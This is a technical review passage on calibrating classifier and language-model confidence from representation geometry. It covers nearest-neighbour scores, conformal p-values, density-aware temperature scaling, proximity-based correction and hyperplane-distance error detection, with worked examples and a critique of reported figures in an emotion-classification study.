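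Chance also distorts the votes. Suppose that in one region of representation space the predicted class is right for 80% of inputs, and that each neighbour there independently has an 80% chance of belonging to that class. With k = 10, about 11% of inputs get a unanimous vote and about 12% get six votes or fewer, but the prediction has the same 80% chance of being correct for all of them. Using the raw vote share as the confidence would give an ECE of about 0.10 in this region, even with unlimited test data. With k = 100 the ECE would be about 0.03, but 100 neighbours cover a wider area, where the true share of cats may differ. Logistic regression on a calibration set can reduce both distortions by pulling extreme votes towards the base rate.

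### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare two distances instead of counting votes:

trust score = distance to the nearest example of any other class / distance to the nearest example of the predicted class

The method first discards training examples in sparse regions, so that a single mislabelled outlier is less likely to determine the score. If the nearest cat is 1.5 away from the input and the nearest example of another class is a dog 3 away, the prediction "cat" scores 2 and the prediction "dog" would score 0.5. A score below 1 means that the closest remaining example belongs to a different class from the one predicted.

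Unlike a raw distance, the ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the layer's outputs. But it ignores how far away both examples are, since distances of 150 and 300 give the same score of 2 as distances of 1 and 2. The trust score therefore measures which class is closer but doesn't measure whether the input is unfamiliar. Converting the score to a probability also requires a fitted map. Jiang and colleagues tested how well high and low scores identify right and wrong predictions, which is a test of discrimination rather than calibration.

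### Turning neighbour counts into p-values

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) look for an input's neighbours at every layer of the network. They reason that the representation of a misclassified input must move from the right class towards the wrong one at some layer, so its neighbours' labels should change between layers.

For each candidate label, their method counts the neighbours with a different label and adds up the counts over all layers. Suppose a network has three layers and k = 10, and the 30 neighbours of a photograph are 24 cats, five dogs and a horse. The counts are 6 for "cat", 25 for "dog" and 29 for "horse". A high count means the training data provide little evidence for the label.

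The method then uses conformal prediction, a general technique for judging whether a label looks unusual compared with past examples. It computes the same count for each example in a calibration set, using that example's true label. The p-value of a candidate label is the share of calibration examples whose counts are at least as high:

p = (1 + number of calibration counts at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration examples)

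If 39 of 99 calibration examples have counts of 6 or more, one has a count of 25 or more and none reaches 29, the p-values are 0.40 for "cat", 0.02 for "dog" and 0.01 for "horse". (Papernot and McDaniel omit the two added 1s. This makes little difference with their 750 or 850 calibration examples, but the guarantee below needs them.)

A prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above a chosen threshold ε. With ε = 0.05 the set here is "cat", and with ε = 0.01 it is "cat" and "dog". The set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The true label's count is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100 counts. Its p-value is therefore 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, and the set for ε = 0.05 misses the true label only in those cases.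 This holds for any score, however badly the network performs, although a poor score produces large sets.

### Why coverage differs from calibration

The guarantee is about coverage, the share of all inputs whose set contains the true label. Suppose a method aims for 90% coverage on 1,000 inputs with three classes. It gives 800 inputs a single label, which is right 700 times, and gives the other 200 all three labels, which always include the true one. Coverage is 90%, but only 87.5% of the single labels are right. A method could even reach 90% coverage while ignoring the input, by listing every label for a random 90% of cases and none for the rest. Such methods fix the overall error rate and let the set change size, whereas a confidence describes one predicted label and changes from input to input.

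Conformal p-values are not calibrated confidences either. Papernot and McDaniel predict the label with the highest p-value and call that p-value the prediction's credibility. They define "confidence" as one minus the second-highest p-value, which is 0.98 in the example. Neither number is the probability that the photograph shows a cat. In a classifier that is almost always right, credibility is usually the p-value of the true label, and those p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there are few ties. About half of the predictions would then have a credibility below 0.5 even though nearly all were correct, and the ECE would be around 0.5.

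This helps explain why, in the paper's reliability diagrams for handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs (with k = 75), softmax confidence was closer to the diagonal than credibility was. Papernot and McDaniel respond that the softmax gave almost every test image a confidence above 0.8, while credibility used more of its range, but using more of the range does not make a score calibrated.

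Credibility is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. It was below 10% for geometrically distorted images and for images from unknown classes, compared with softmax confidences of 20% to 50%. By the conformal argument, at most about one familiar input in ten should have a credibility that low. But the method doesn't measure distance directly. If a bicycle's nearest neighbours were cats at every layer, its credibility as a cat would be high even if those neighbours were far away.

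### When the coverage guarantee fails

CONFIDE, from *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026), applies the same idea to language models that classify text. It uses a single layer and replaces the count with a ratio. For each label, it divides the average distance to the k nearest examples with that label by the average distance to the k nearest examples with other labels. This ratio is close to the inverse of the trust score, and CONFIDE computes a conformal p-value from it. Vellore and Jha tested the system on four models, ranging from BERT-tiny (about 4 million parameters) to RoBERTa-large (about 355 million).

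Coverage often fell below the target, especially for less common classes. In CoLA, a task that asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, CONFIDE raised BERT-tiny's accuracy from 58.6% to 69.0%. But about 69% of the evaluation sentences are acceptable, so answering "acceptable" every time would do equally well. Coverage of unacceptable sentences fell to zero once ε exceeded 0.25, which suggests that CONFIDE was doing something similar.

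On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, overall coverage was close to the target, but BERT-tiny with CONFIDE answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose answer was "false". The ordinary guarantee allows this because it averages over classes. A stricter version compares each candidate label only with calibration examples of the same label, which guarantees coverage for each class. It improved coverage of the "false" class on BoolQ but did not reach the target everywhere.

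Vellore and Jha attribute the remaining failures to data that are not exchangeable. Such failures can arise when the test data differ from the calibration data, or when the calibration examples come from the training set, which makes new inputs look unusual by comparison.

### Using distance to set the temperature

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, ignore the neighbours' labels and use only their distances. Their Density-Aware Calibration (DAC) is a hybrid method that gives each input its own temperature, which is higher when the input lies far from the training data. It works as follows:

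1. Run the training examples through the network and store their representations at several layers, scaled so that each has a length of 1.
2. For a new input, find the distance s_l to its kth nearest training example at each layer l.
3. Combine the distances into a temperature, T(x) = w_0 + w_1 s_1 + … + w_L s_L.
4. Divide the input's logits by T(x) and apply the softmax.

Tomani and colleagues choose the weights that minimise the squared error of the class probabilities on a calibration set. They don't allow negative layer weights, because a negative weight would raise confidence for inputs far from the data.

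Suppose a network has two such layers and the fitted values are w_0 = 0.6, w_1 = 1 and w_2 = 0.5. Two photographs both get logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. The first lies near the training data, with distances of 0.2 and 0.4, so its temperature is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0 and its confidence is 0.84. The second has distances of 0.7 and 1.0, which give a temperature of 1.8 and a confidence of 0.66. The predicted class is "cat" in both cases. Ordinary temperature scaling would give both photographs the same confidence.

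Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks can be highly confident arbitrarily far from the data, and DAC doesn't prevent this. Representations of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the temperature in this example never exceeds 3.6, which can't offset logit gaps that grow without limit.

### How much the distances helped

Tomani and colleagues tested DAC on twelve pairs of model and dataset, combining it with five existing calibration methods. They used clean test images and versions with 18 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. They computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins and averaged it over all conditions. The table gives half of the results for temperature scaling, in per cent.

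| Dataset and model | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 19.27 | 4.96 | 4.49 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 34.41 | 11.54 | 6.49 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 23.83 | 8.80 | 8.77 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 13.28 | 6.59 | 4.81 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | 11.71 | 7.17 | 4.40 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.78 | 4.23 | 3.80 |

The drop from 11.54% to 6.49% for VGG16 is the largest for temperature scaling. Over all twelve pairs, the average fell from 7.3% to 6.1%, and the median improvement was about 0.7 percentage points. For ViT-B, a Vision Transformer, temperature scaling had made calibration worse, and DAC did little more than reverse that.

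DAC lowered ECE in 59 of the 60 combinations. The exception was DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100 with DIA, a flexible method that passes the logits through a fitted neural network. There, ECE rose from 11.02% to 15.01%. Equal-size bins gave almost the same figures and the Brier score also got worse, so the rise was not an artefact of binning. Adding DAC to another calibration method can therefore make calibration worse.

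There is good evidence that the distances contain information that the classifier's outputs lack, and that the improvement doesn't come only from giving each input its own temperature. Parameterized temperature scaling also computes a temperature for each input, but it uses only the classifier's ten most confident class predictions. Its ECE averaged 7.6% over the twelve pairs, slightly worse than with a single temperature, and temperature scaling with DAC beat it on eleven of them.

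DAC's fitted weights are further evidence for this, since they were large for only a few layers and never for the logits. Using every layer of a ResNet18 instead of a selection did not necessarily improve calibration, which Tomani and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

### Equal confidence, unequal accuracy

Suppose a classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.7. Half of its inputs lie in sparse regions, where it is right 50% of the time, and half lie in dense regions, where it is right 90% of the time. Overall accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is 0, but the confidence is 20 points too high in the sparse regions and 20 points too low in the dense ones. A function of the confidence alone cannot correct this, because it would give every prediction the same new value.

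*Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to motivate a different measure, PIECE. PIECE groups predictions by confidence and proximity before comparing confidence with accuracy, so it equals 0.2 here. Proximity is exp(−d), where d is the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours, so it is close to 1 in dense regions and close to 0 in sparse ones.

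A study of 504 publicly available ImageNet models tested whether accuracy at a given confidence depends on proximity, or how close an image is to its nearest neighbours. For each model, it took the fifth of the images with the highest proximity and the fifth with the lowest, matched images from the two groups by confidence, and compared the groups' accuracy. The difference was statistically significant in over 80% of the models, or 72% after correcting for multiple tests. Most models were less accurate on images in sparse regions than on confidence-matched images in dense ones, and temperature scaling barely changed this. Overfitting may be one cause. In sparse regions, one example model's accuracy was 31.67 points lower on new images than on training images, but in dense regions it was only 0.6 points lower.

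Their correction, ProCal, estimates the probability of being correct from confidence and proximity together. For classifiers with continuous confidences it uses Bayes' rule:

P(correct | c, D) = f_right(c, D) / (f_right(c, D) + f_wrong(c, D) × (1 − a)/a)

Here c is the original confidence, D is the proximity and a is the overall accuracy. The densities f_right and f_wrong describe how common a given combination of confidence and proximity is among correct and wrong predictions. ProCal estimates them by placing a small bell curve at each calibration example and averaging the curves. This is practical because the densities have only two dimensions, while the representations may have hundreds.

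With an accuracy of 80%, (1 − a)/a is 0.25. Suppose two predictions both have a confidence of 0.9. The first is in a dense region, where f_right is 4 and f_wrong is 0.5, so its corrected confidence is 4 / (4 + 0.125), or 0.97. The second is in a sparse region, where f_right is 0.5 and f_wrong is 1, so its corrected confidence is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 0.67. The calibration data determine whether confidence rises or falls with distance, whereas DAC assumes that it should fall. But the formula corrects only the confidence in the predicted class.

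When Xiong and colleagues added ProCal to temperature scaling for a ResNet50 on ImageNet, ECE fell from 5.12% to 1.80% and PIECE from 5.46% to 2.57%. But much of that gain may come from ProCal's flexibility rather than from proximity. A multi-class version of isotonic regression, which ignores proximity, had a lower ECE (1.03%) and PIECE (1.98%) on the same model.

Adding proximity to isotonic regression is a fairer test of its value. ProCal has a second version for methods like this, which produce stepped confidences. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and proximity, then shifts the confidences in each bin to close half the gap between their average and the bin's accuracy. Adding this version to isotonic regression reduced PIECE from 3.39% to 2.21% for an MLP-Mixer and from 1.80% to 1.26% for the BeiT transformer, but only from 1.98% to 1.88% for the ResNet50.

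Small PIECE values are hard to interpret because chance alone can produce them. The measure uses 150 bins, so a test set of 25,000 images puts about 167 in each bin. With that few, a perfectly calibrated classifier would still have a PIECE of about 1.3% if all its confidences were 0.95, and about 2.5% if they were all 0.8.

### Correcting each region separately

Proximity distinguishes sparse regions from dense ones, but a classifier might also be overconfident in one dense region and underconfident in another. Clustered calibration handles this by dividing the representations into clusters and fitting a separate map for each. A new input gets the map of its nearest cluster. This requires storing only the cluster centres and the maps, but it leaves fewer calibration examples for each fit. With 5,000 examples in 50 equal clusters, each map is fitted to 100 examples, and at 80% accuracy a cluster's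 observed accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

Fixed clusters also put a sharp boundary between neighbouring inputs. A smoother method takes the labelled examples nearest an input and averages the outcome (1 if the classifier was correct, 0 if wrong) minus the confidence. If the classifier's average confidence on these neighbours is 0.8 but it got only 60% of them right, the average difference is −0.2, and a confidence of 0.8 on the input should drop to about 0.6. This method uses the classifier's own record on the neighbours, which their labels and distances don't contain.

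*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this idea to twelve base language models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. Base models haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. The four benchmarks covered medical questions, general knowledge (in two versions) and human preferences between two responses. The average weights each example by exp(−distance²/σ²), so closer examples count more, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

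The method also learns the space in which it measures distance. If overconfident and underconfident examples lie close together, their errors cancel and the local average is near zero. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore train a new representation to make the squared local averages as large as possible. Alone, this goal would isolate every training example, so each local average would be a single example's random error. To prevent this, they add a penalty for neighbourhoods with too little total weight.

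In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, calibration error was at least 0.06 higher in the worse of the overconfident and underconfident regions than over the whole test set. This error is a version of ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins. In those 18 combinations, the worse region contained 41% of the test examples on average, so the problem was not confined to rare inputs. Other combinations had mostly uniform overconfidence, which a single temperature could address.

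Averaging calibration errors over neighbours in the models' original hidden states mostly recovered the overall overconfidence and did not distinguish overconfident predictions from underconfident ones. Inputs that a model represents similarly can therefore have different calibration errors. This is a problem for any method that assumes an off-the-shelf representation will reveal local miscalibration.

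Local correction reduced calibration error in both kinds of region, and its advantage over isotonic regression was largest where errors varied most between inputs. But this comparison favours the local method, because the same learned field defined the regions and corrected the confidences in them. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling both improved calibration over the full test sets, but did less well within the regions.

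### Memory, the choice of k, and borrowed embeddings

Neighbour methods must store reference examples for as long as the classifier is in use. Xiong and colleagues used 25,000 ImageNet images, whose embeddings took up 229 MB. At that rate, embeddings of all 1.28 million training images would take up about 12 GB. Finding the neighbours took 0.04 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.6 milliseconds to run the classifier. With the density calculation included, the method added about 12% to the time per image.

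Storing a vector for every word fragment of a text takes much more memory than storing one summary vector per text. In RoBERTa-large, a text of 512 fragments produces 512 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or about 2.1 MB at four bytes per number. At that size, the roughly 9,000 training examples of BoolQ would take up about 19 GB, compared with 37 MB for summary vectors. Vellore and Jha ran out of GPU memory when they used the full set of vectors on tasks with long texts, and found that the summary vector gave similar accuracy.

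The best k depends on how many reference examples there are. Tomani and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 10 for ImageNet, where they kept only 1% of the training images. The tenth neighbour in a 1% sample is about as far away as the thousandth in the full set, so the ImageNet neighbourhoods were the widest even though k was smallest. DAC improved calibration at every k they tried from 1 to 200. Xiong and colleagues recommend 10 to 50 because their results got worse above that. Voting limits k more strictly, because with 25 reference images per class and k = 100, at least 75 votes must go to classes other than the correct one, however clear the image is.

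Many commercial language models don't expose their hidden states, so an outsider who wants to use nearest neighbours needs embeddings from another model. Vellore and Jha propose exported embeddings as a substitute, but their experiments use the hidden states of the models they test.

Another model's embeddings could reveal errors that a classifier's own embeddings don't. If an image classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, its own embeddings may place the photograph among wolves, whose labels all support the mistake, while a different model's might place it among huskies. But a second model's embeddings can't show where the classifier has merged inputs that it should keep apart, and they may make a photograph look unusual because of a feature that has no effect on the classifier. Anyone who uses another model's embeddings therefore needs to fit the calibration map to the original classifier's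 right and wrong predictions, and check on separate examples that adding the neighbours gives better confidence estimates than the output probability alone.

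## Can distance from a decision boundary show when a language model is wrong?

A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, called the separating hyperplane, and an input's distance from it can serve as a geometric score. An input close to the boundary could almost as easily belong to the other class, so a prediction there deserves less confidence than one far away. This method only needs to store the hyperplane, while nearest-neighbour methods have to keep thousands of labelled examples in memory.

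### Measuring the distance

A linear classifier for two classes has a weight vector w and an offset b. For a representation h it computes w·h + b, where w·h multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products. It predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative, so the hyperplane consists of the points where the result is 0. The signed distance from h to the hyperplane is

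d(h) = (w·h + b) / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The sign tells us which side h is on, and the absolute value is the straight-line distance.

Suppose w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so ‖w‖ = 5. The point (3, 4) has a signed distance of (9 + 16 − 5)/5 = 4. The point (1, 1) is on the same side, but its distance is only (3 + 4 − 5)/5 = 0.4, so a small change could move it across the boundary. The origin is on the other side, with a signed distance of −1.

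Like other geometric scores, this distance needs a fitted function to convert it into a probability. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) notes that Platt scaling was first developed to do this for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that also separates classes with a hyperplane.

The last layer of a neural network already contains hyperplanes of this kind. The boundary between two classes with logits z_i and z_j and weight vectors w_i and w_j is where the logits are equal, and the signed distance from it is the rescaled logit gap, (z_i − z_j)/‖w_i − w_j‖. With only two classes, this distance ranks predictions exactly as the maximum softmax probability does. A hyperplane can add information beyond the logits only if it comes from an earlier layer or a separately trained classifier.

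### Emotions in Reddit comments

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, train separate classifiers at every layer. Their data come from GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments that human raters labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". They kept the comments with a single label on which several raters agreed, about 83% of the total. The two main models were Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, and Mistral-7B, which has 32. The procedure has five steps:

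1. Ask the language model to choose one emotion from a shuffled list, and compare its answer with the human label.
2. At each layer, average the representations of all the tokens (words or word fragments) in the prompt to get one vector.
3. For each pair of emotions, train a logistic regression at each layer on comments that the model labelled correctly. It learns to separate, say, correctly labelled "anger" from correctly labelled "annoyance".
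4. Compute the distances from these hyperplanes for the misclassified comments and for correctly labelled comments that the classifiers did not train on.
5. Train a second logistic regression to predict from the distances at all layers whether the language model was right, and calibrate its probabilities on validation data.

Choi and Weber found that misclassified comments tended to lie between two emotions, the human label and the model's answer, and much closer to the hyperplane separating the two than correctly classified comments did. For example, a comment labeled "anger" that the model called "annoyance" would typically lie between those emotions rather than among ordinary "annoyance" comments. Misclassified comments were slightly closer to the human label in early layers and slightly closer to the model's answer in late layers. Overfitting of the hyperplanes can't explain the difference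 between misclassified and correctly classified comments, because neither group was used to fit them.

For the second regression, Choi and Weber used only pairs of emotions with at least 25 correct and 25 misclassified comments, and split the data 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets. This left 180 pairs for Gemma, with 3,858 correct and 8,748 misclassified cases, and 122 pairs for Mistral, with 5,254 and 15,216. They then repeated the whole procedure on LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model with further training to follow instructions. (Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B gave too few correct answers to include.)

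| Model | Accuracy of second regression | Majority baseline | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.6% | 69.4% | 0.813 | 0.011 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.7% | 82.2% | 0.871 | 0.007 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 80.1% | 75.6% | 0.822 | 0.011 |

Accuracy here means how often the second regression correctly predicts whether the language model was right. The language models matched the human label on only 14% to 21% of comments, so the majority baseline always predicts "wrong". The regression beat this baseline by 3.5 to 8.2 percentage points. The AUROCs are more impressive, at above 0.8 in all cases.

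### Numbers that don't add up

The reported Mistral baseline of 82.2% doesn't match the paper's own case counts. Of the 20,470 Mistral cases, 15,216 are misclassified, which is 74.3%. For Gemma, the same calculation gives exactly the reported 69.4%. Random sampling of the test set is unlikely to explain the difference, because the share of wrong answers in a random fifth of the cases would typically be within one point of 74.3%. If 74.3% is the right baseline, the method's gain on Mistral is 11.4 points, more than three times the gain implied by the reported figures.

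The numbers of pairs are also puzzling. Choi and Weber report 122 pairs for Mistral, but the 16 emotions they used can form only 120. For Gemma, 180 pairs with at least 25 correct cases each would need at least 4,500 correct cases if each comment counted towards only one pair, but there are only 3,858. Some comments must therefore count towards more than one pair. This makes sense, because a comment correctly labelled "joy" can help test both joy against anger and joy against sadness. But it means the test cases are not all independent, and a comment in the training data for one pair might be in the test data for another. Choi and Weber don't say whether their split prevents this.

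These discrepancies make the exact size of the benefit uncertain, but they cast little doubt on the basic finding that errors lie closer to the hyperplane.

### Choosing the hyperplane without the answer

More seriously, the method uses the human label to choose the hyperplane for a wrong answer, and a deployed system doesn't have that label. When the model labels a comment "annoyance", the system might measure the comment's distance from the hyperplane between annoyance and joy. If the comment is really angry, it probably lies far from that hyperplane, so the wrong answer would look safe.

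An appendix to the paper describes the intended use, but it starts from "a given labeled GoEmotions prompt". The regression then estimates the probability that the model's answer is the true emotion instead of one alternative emotion. Choi and Weber give no rule for choosing the alternative when a prompt has no label.

This pairwise probability is also different from a confidence. Let r_j be the probability that the answer is right if we already know that the true emotion is either the answer or emotion j. The ratio (1 − r_j)/r_j is then how likely emotion j is relative to the answer. If every r_j is exact, the overall probability of a correct answer is

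P(correct) = 1 / (1 + Σ_j (1 − r_j)/r_j),

where the sum runs over all the alternatives. With 19 alternatives and r_j = 0.8 for each, this is 1/(1 + 19 × 0.25), or 0.17. An answer that looks 80% safe against each rival would have only a 17% chance of being right. So even perfect calibration within pairs wouldn't justify using one pair's probability as the model's confidence.

A usable version could compare the answer with the second most probable emotion according to the model's logits. This takes little compute, but it fails when the true emotion ranks third or lower. It could instead measure the distance from every hyperplane that involves the answer and keep the smallest. That should usually find the strongest alternative, but the smallest of 19 noisy distances will often be small for correct answers too, so the second regression would need refitting on smallest distances. A system could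 also combine all the pairwise probabilities with the formula above and then recalibrate the result, because errors in the individual probabilities add up.

Any rule must treat right and wrong answers alike and ignore the human label until the final scoring. I expect AUROC to fall under any of these rules, but the published results don't show how far. The system would also still be unable to detect some errors. For Gemma, eight of the 28 categories had too few correct answers to get hyperplanes, so the system couldn't compare an answer with any of those categories.

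### One boundary between right and wrong

A different design avoids the problem by training a single classifier to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the answers are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) describes the underlying hypothesis that one hyperplane in a model's representation space can separate the two. The system then needs human labels only for training.

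*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares this kind of classifier with other geometric scores, after reducing the representations to eight dimensions. For telling correct answers from incorrect ones, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.771 for distance from the two class centres, 0.748 for voting among ten nearest neighbours, and 0.701 for local density.

The hyperplane and the class centres nearly tied, evidently because their boundaries were similar. If we assign each point to the nearer of two centres, the boundary is also a hyperplane, halfway between the centres and perpendicular to the line joining them. Logistic regression could have produced a different one. Density did worse because correct and incorrect answers formed clusters of similar shape in different places.

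### What an ECE of 0.011 can show

An ECE of 0.011 sounds excellent, but the test set is too small to establish calibration that good. A fifth of Gemma's 12,606 cases is about 2,500. If we pool them into ten equal-size bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an expected ECE of about 0.02, by the formula for small test sets given earlier. A true error of 0.01 in every bin would raise that by less than 0.002. The reported value is therefore compatible with perfect calibration and with a small but real error. For Mistral, which has about 4,100 test cases, the expected value under perfect calibration is about 0.015, compared with the reported 0.007. (These expected values come from the case counts and do not appear in the paper.)

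Both reported values are about half of what chance would typically produce. There may be an innocent reason, such as fewer bins, or equal-width bins with most of the predictions in a few of them. Choi and Weber do not state the number or type of bins or give confidence intervals for the ECE.

The low ECE was almost certainly calculated on pooled pairs, since the smallest pairs would have only about ten test cases each. Pooling can hide errors because overconfidence for one pair of emotions can cancel underconfidence for another within a bin. Such errors seem likely because the second regression for Gemma uses 42 distances as inputs, while the smallest pairs have only about 30 training cases.

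The selection of cases also affects the probabilities. In the Gemma data for the second regression, 30.6% of the answers are correct, compared with 19.4% in the original task, so the probabilities would need adjusting before anyone applied them to ordinary comments.

### When the label is in doubt

Some of the "wrong" answers near a boundary may be reasonable readings of ambiguous comments. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the GoEmotions raters chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of comments. They partly agreed on 80.0%, and on 6.3% no two raters shared a label.

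Choi and Weber's filter removes the worst disagreements, but it can leave a comment that two raters called angry and one called annoyed. If the language model answers "annoyance", the calculation counts that as an error, though the comment's representation may well lie between the two emotions because its wording is ambiguous. Distance from the boundary would still help decide which comments a person should read. But the fitted probability is the chance of matching the raters' chosen label, which is not quite the same as the chance of being right about what the writer felt.

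GoEmotions keeps each rater's label, so researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the comments near a hyperplane are the ones on which raters split between the same two emotions. Either result would be interesting, because language models' outputs track human disagreement poorly. When Inoshita and colleagues sampled repeated answers from four models, the rank correlation between the spread of a model's answers and the spread of the human labels was 0.20 to 0.24. A smaller model trained on GoEmotions reached 0.47.

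### Would the output probabilities do as well?

Choi and Weber compare their method only with the majority baseline, so their results don't show whether distances in representation space are any better than the output probabilities. The pattern they found, with errors mainly near the decision boundary, can also appear in outputs. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern when distance is measured as the difference between the logits of the possible answers.

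A fair comparison would use the same comments and pairs. One regression would apply Platt scaling to the gap between the logits of the model's answer and the alternative for each comment, using the same training and validation cases. Another would use both the gaps and the distances. If adding the distances improves AUROC and the Brier score on the test cases, they contain information that the logits lack. If it doesn't, the logits are enough, and anyone who has them can skip extracting hidden states (the representations inside a language model).

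Output probabilities must be recalibrated before they can be compared fairly with confidence derived from geometry. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026) measured the raw probabilities of six open models on yes-or-no judgements about emotions. Their average confidence was between 0.92 and 0.998, but their accuracy was only 0.71 to 0.84, and their ECE ranged from 0.149 to 0.232. Comparing Choi and Weber's ECE of 0.011 with these raw results would credit geometry for the effect of a fitted map.

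ECE would probably not distinguish the methods at all once each had its own calibration map. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studies language models that answer questions about another model's internal activations. In that study, post-hoc calibration gave nearly every confidence method a low ECE, including methods whose raw confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The remaining differences between methods were in AUROC.

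### Later comparisons

Later studies have made similar comparisons on other tasks. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked language models whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half of the conclusions did. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear classifier on its hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures it had not trained on.

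Most of that information was also in the output. The logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" had an AUROC of 0.887. This gap was above zero for every conclusion but tended to be larger for valid ones, and moving the threshold from zero to a single fitted value raised the model's accuracy to 81.0%. Because the model always said "yes", its answer was correct exactly when the conclusion was valid, so both AUROCs also measure how well its errors can be detected. In Qwen3-8B, the AUROCs for validity were almost equal, at 0.989 for the hidden states and 0.980 for the logit gap, and the confidence interval for the difference barely excluded zero. These are artificial problems with exact labels, and Villuri and colleagues note that the pattern may not hold on natural tasks with noisy labels, which would include GoEmotions.

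They also found that when the models had to write out conclusions, ten simple features of the answer's text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, therefore built a much stronger baseline from the text of the question and answer, the answer's length and format, the token probabilities, and the agreement among repeated answers. They added a score from a logistic regression on the hidden states of one layer, about 70% of the way through the network, and compared AUROC on the same cases.

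| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 (0.045 to 0.075) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 (0.001 to 0.008) |

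The multiple-choice questions concern cybersecurity. In the identifier task, the models had to recall the catalogue codes of software weaknesses and attack techniques, and an answer counted as wrong if it included a code that doesn't exist. Hidden states alone detected invented codes very well, but they added almost nothing to the baseline, which was already close to perfect.

The gain from hidden states also depends on how much of the model's response the baseline includes. Llama often explained its multiple-choice answers, but the original baseline included only the text of the chosen option. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the baseline's score rose to 0.769 and the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

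*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows the same dependence on the baseline more clearly. Hidden states raised AUROC from 0.530 to 0.683 when the baseline contained only the probabilities of the model's words. When the baseline also contained features of the question, they raised it from 0.681 to 0.734, and the confidence interval for that gain included zero.

Choi and Weber's AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.87 are comparable to the "hidden states alone" column, but their distances had the advantage of being computed using the true label. On this evidence, the distances would probably improve on recalibrated output probabilities by a few hundredths of AUROC at most, and perhaps not at all. Li and colleagues tested only ranking, so their results don't show whether such a gain would also make the probabilities more accurate. Testing this on GoEmotions would take little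 extra computation, because the same model run produces both the hidden states and the logits.

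## Does the path through the layers reveal errors that the output probability misses?

Choi and Weber measured a comment's distance from a hyperplane at every layer, but they did not look at how its representation moved between layers. Two answers can have the same final representation, and so the same output probability, after very different changes in earlier layers. If these changes tend to differ between right and wrong answers, they could help detect errors that the output probability misses.

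### How an answer gets a path

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, is a stack of blocks. It keeps a running vector, or state, for each token, and every block adds two vectors to that state. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, describe a block in two steps. If h is the state that the block receives, then

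- after attention, h′ = h + Attn(h);
- after the MLP, h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention adds information from other tokens in the text. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that processes each token separately, and researchers think it holds much of a model's factual knowledge. Each addition from attention or the MLP slightly moves the state at the position where the model gives its answer. These successive states form a path, but the logits depend only on its last point.

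Suppose a two-dimensional state starts at (0, 0) and two blocks each add one vector. On a straight path, both blocks add (1.5, 2), and the state ends at (3, 4). On a path that doubles back, the first block adds (6, 8) and the second adds (−3, −4), so the state again ends at (3, 4). One way to tell these paths apart is to divide the net displacement by the path length:

‖u_1 + … + u_L‖ / (‖u_1‖ + … + ‖u_L‖)

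Here u_l is the vector that block l adds. Both paths have a net displacement of 5. The straight path has a length of 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, so its ratio is 1. The other has a length of 10 + 5 = 15, so its ratio is 0.33.

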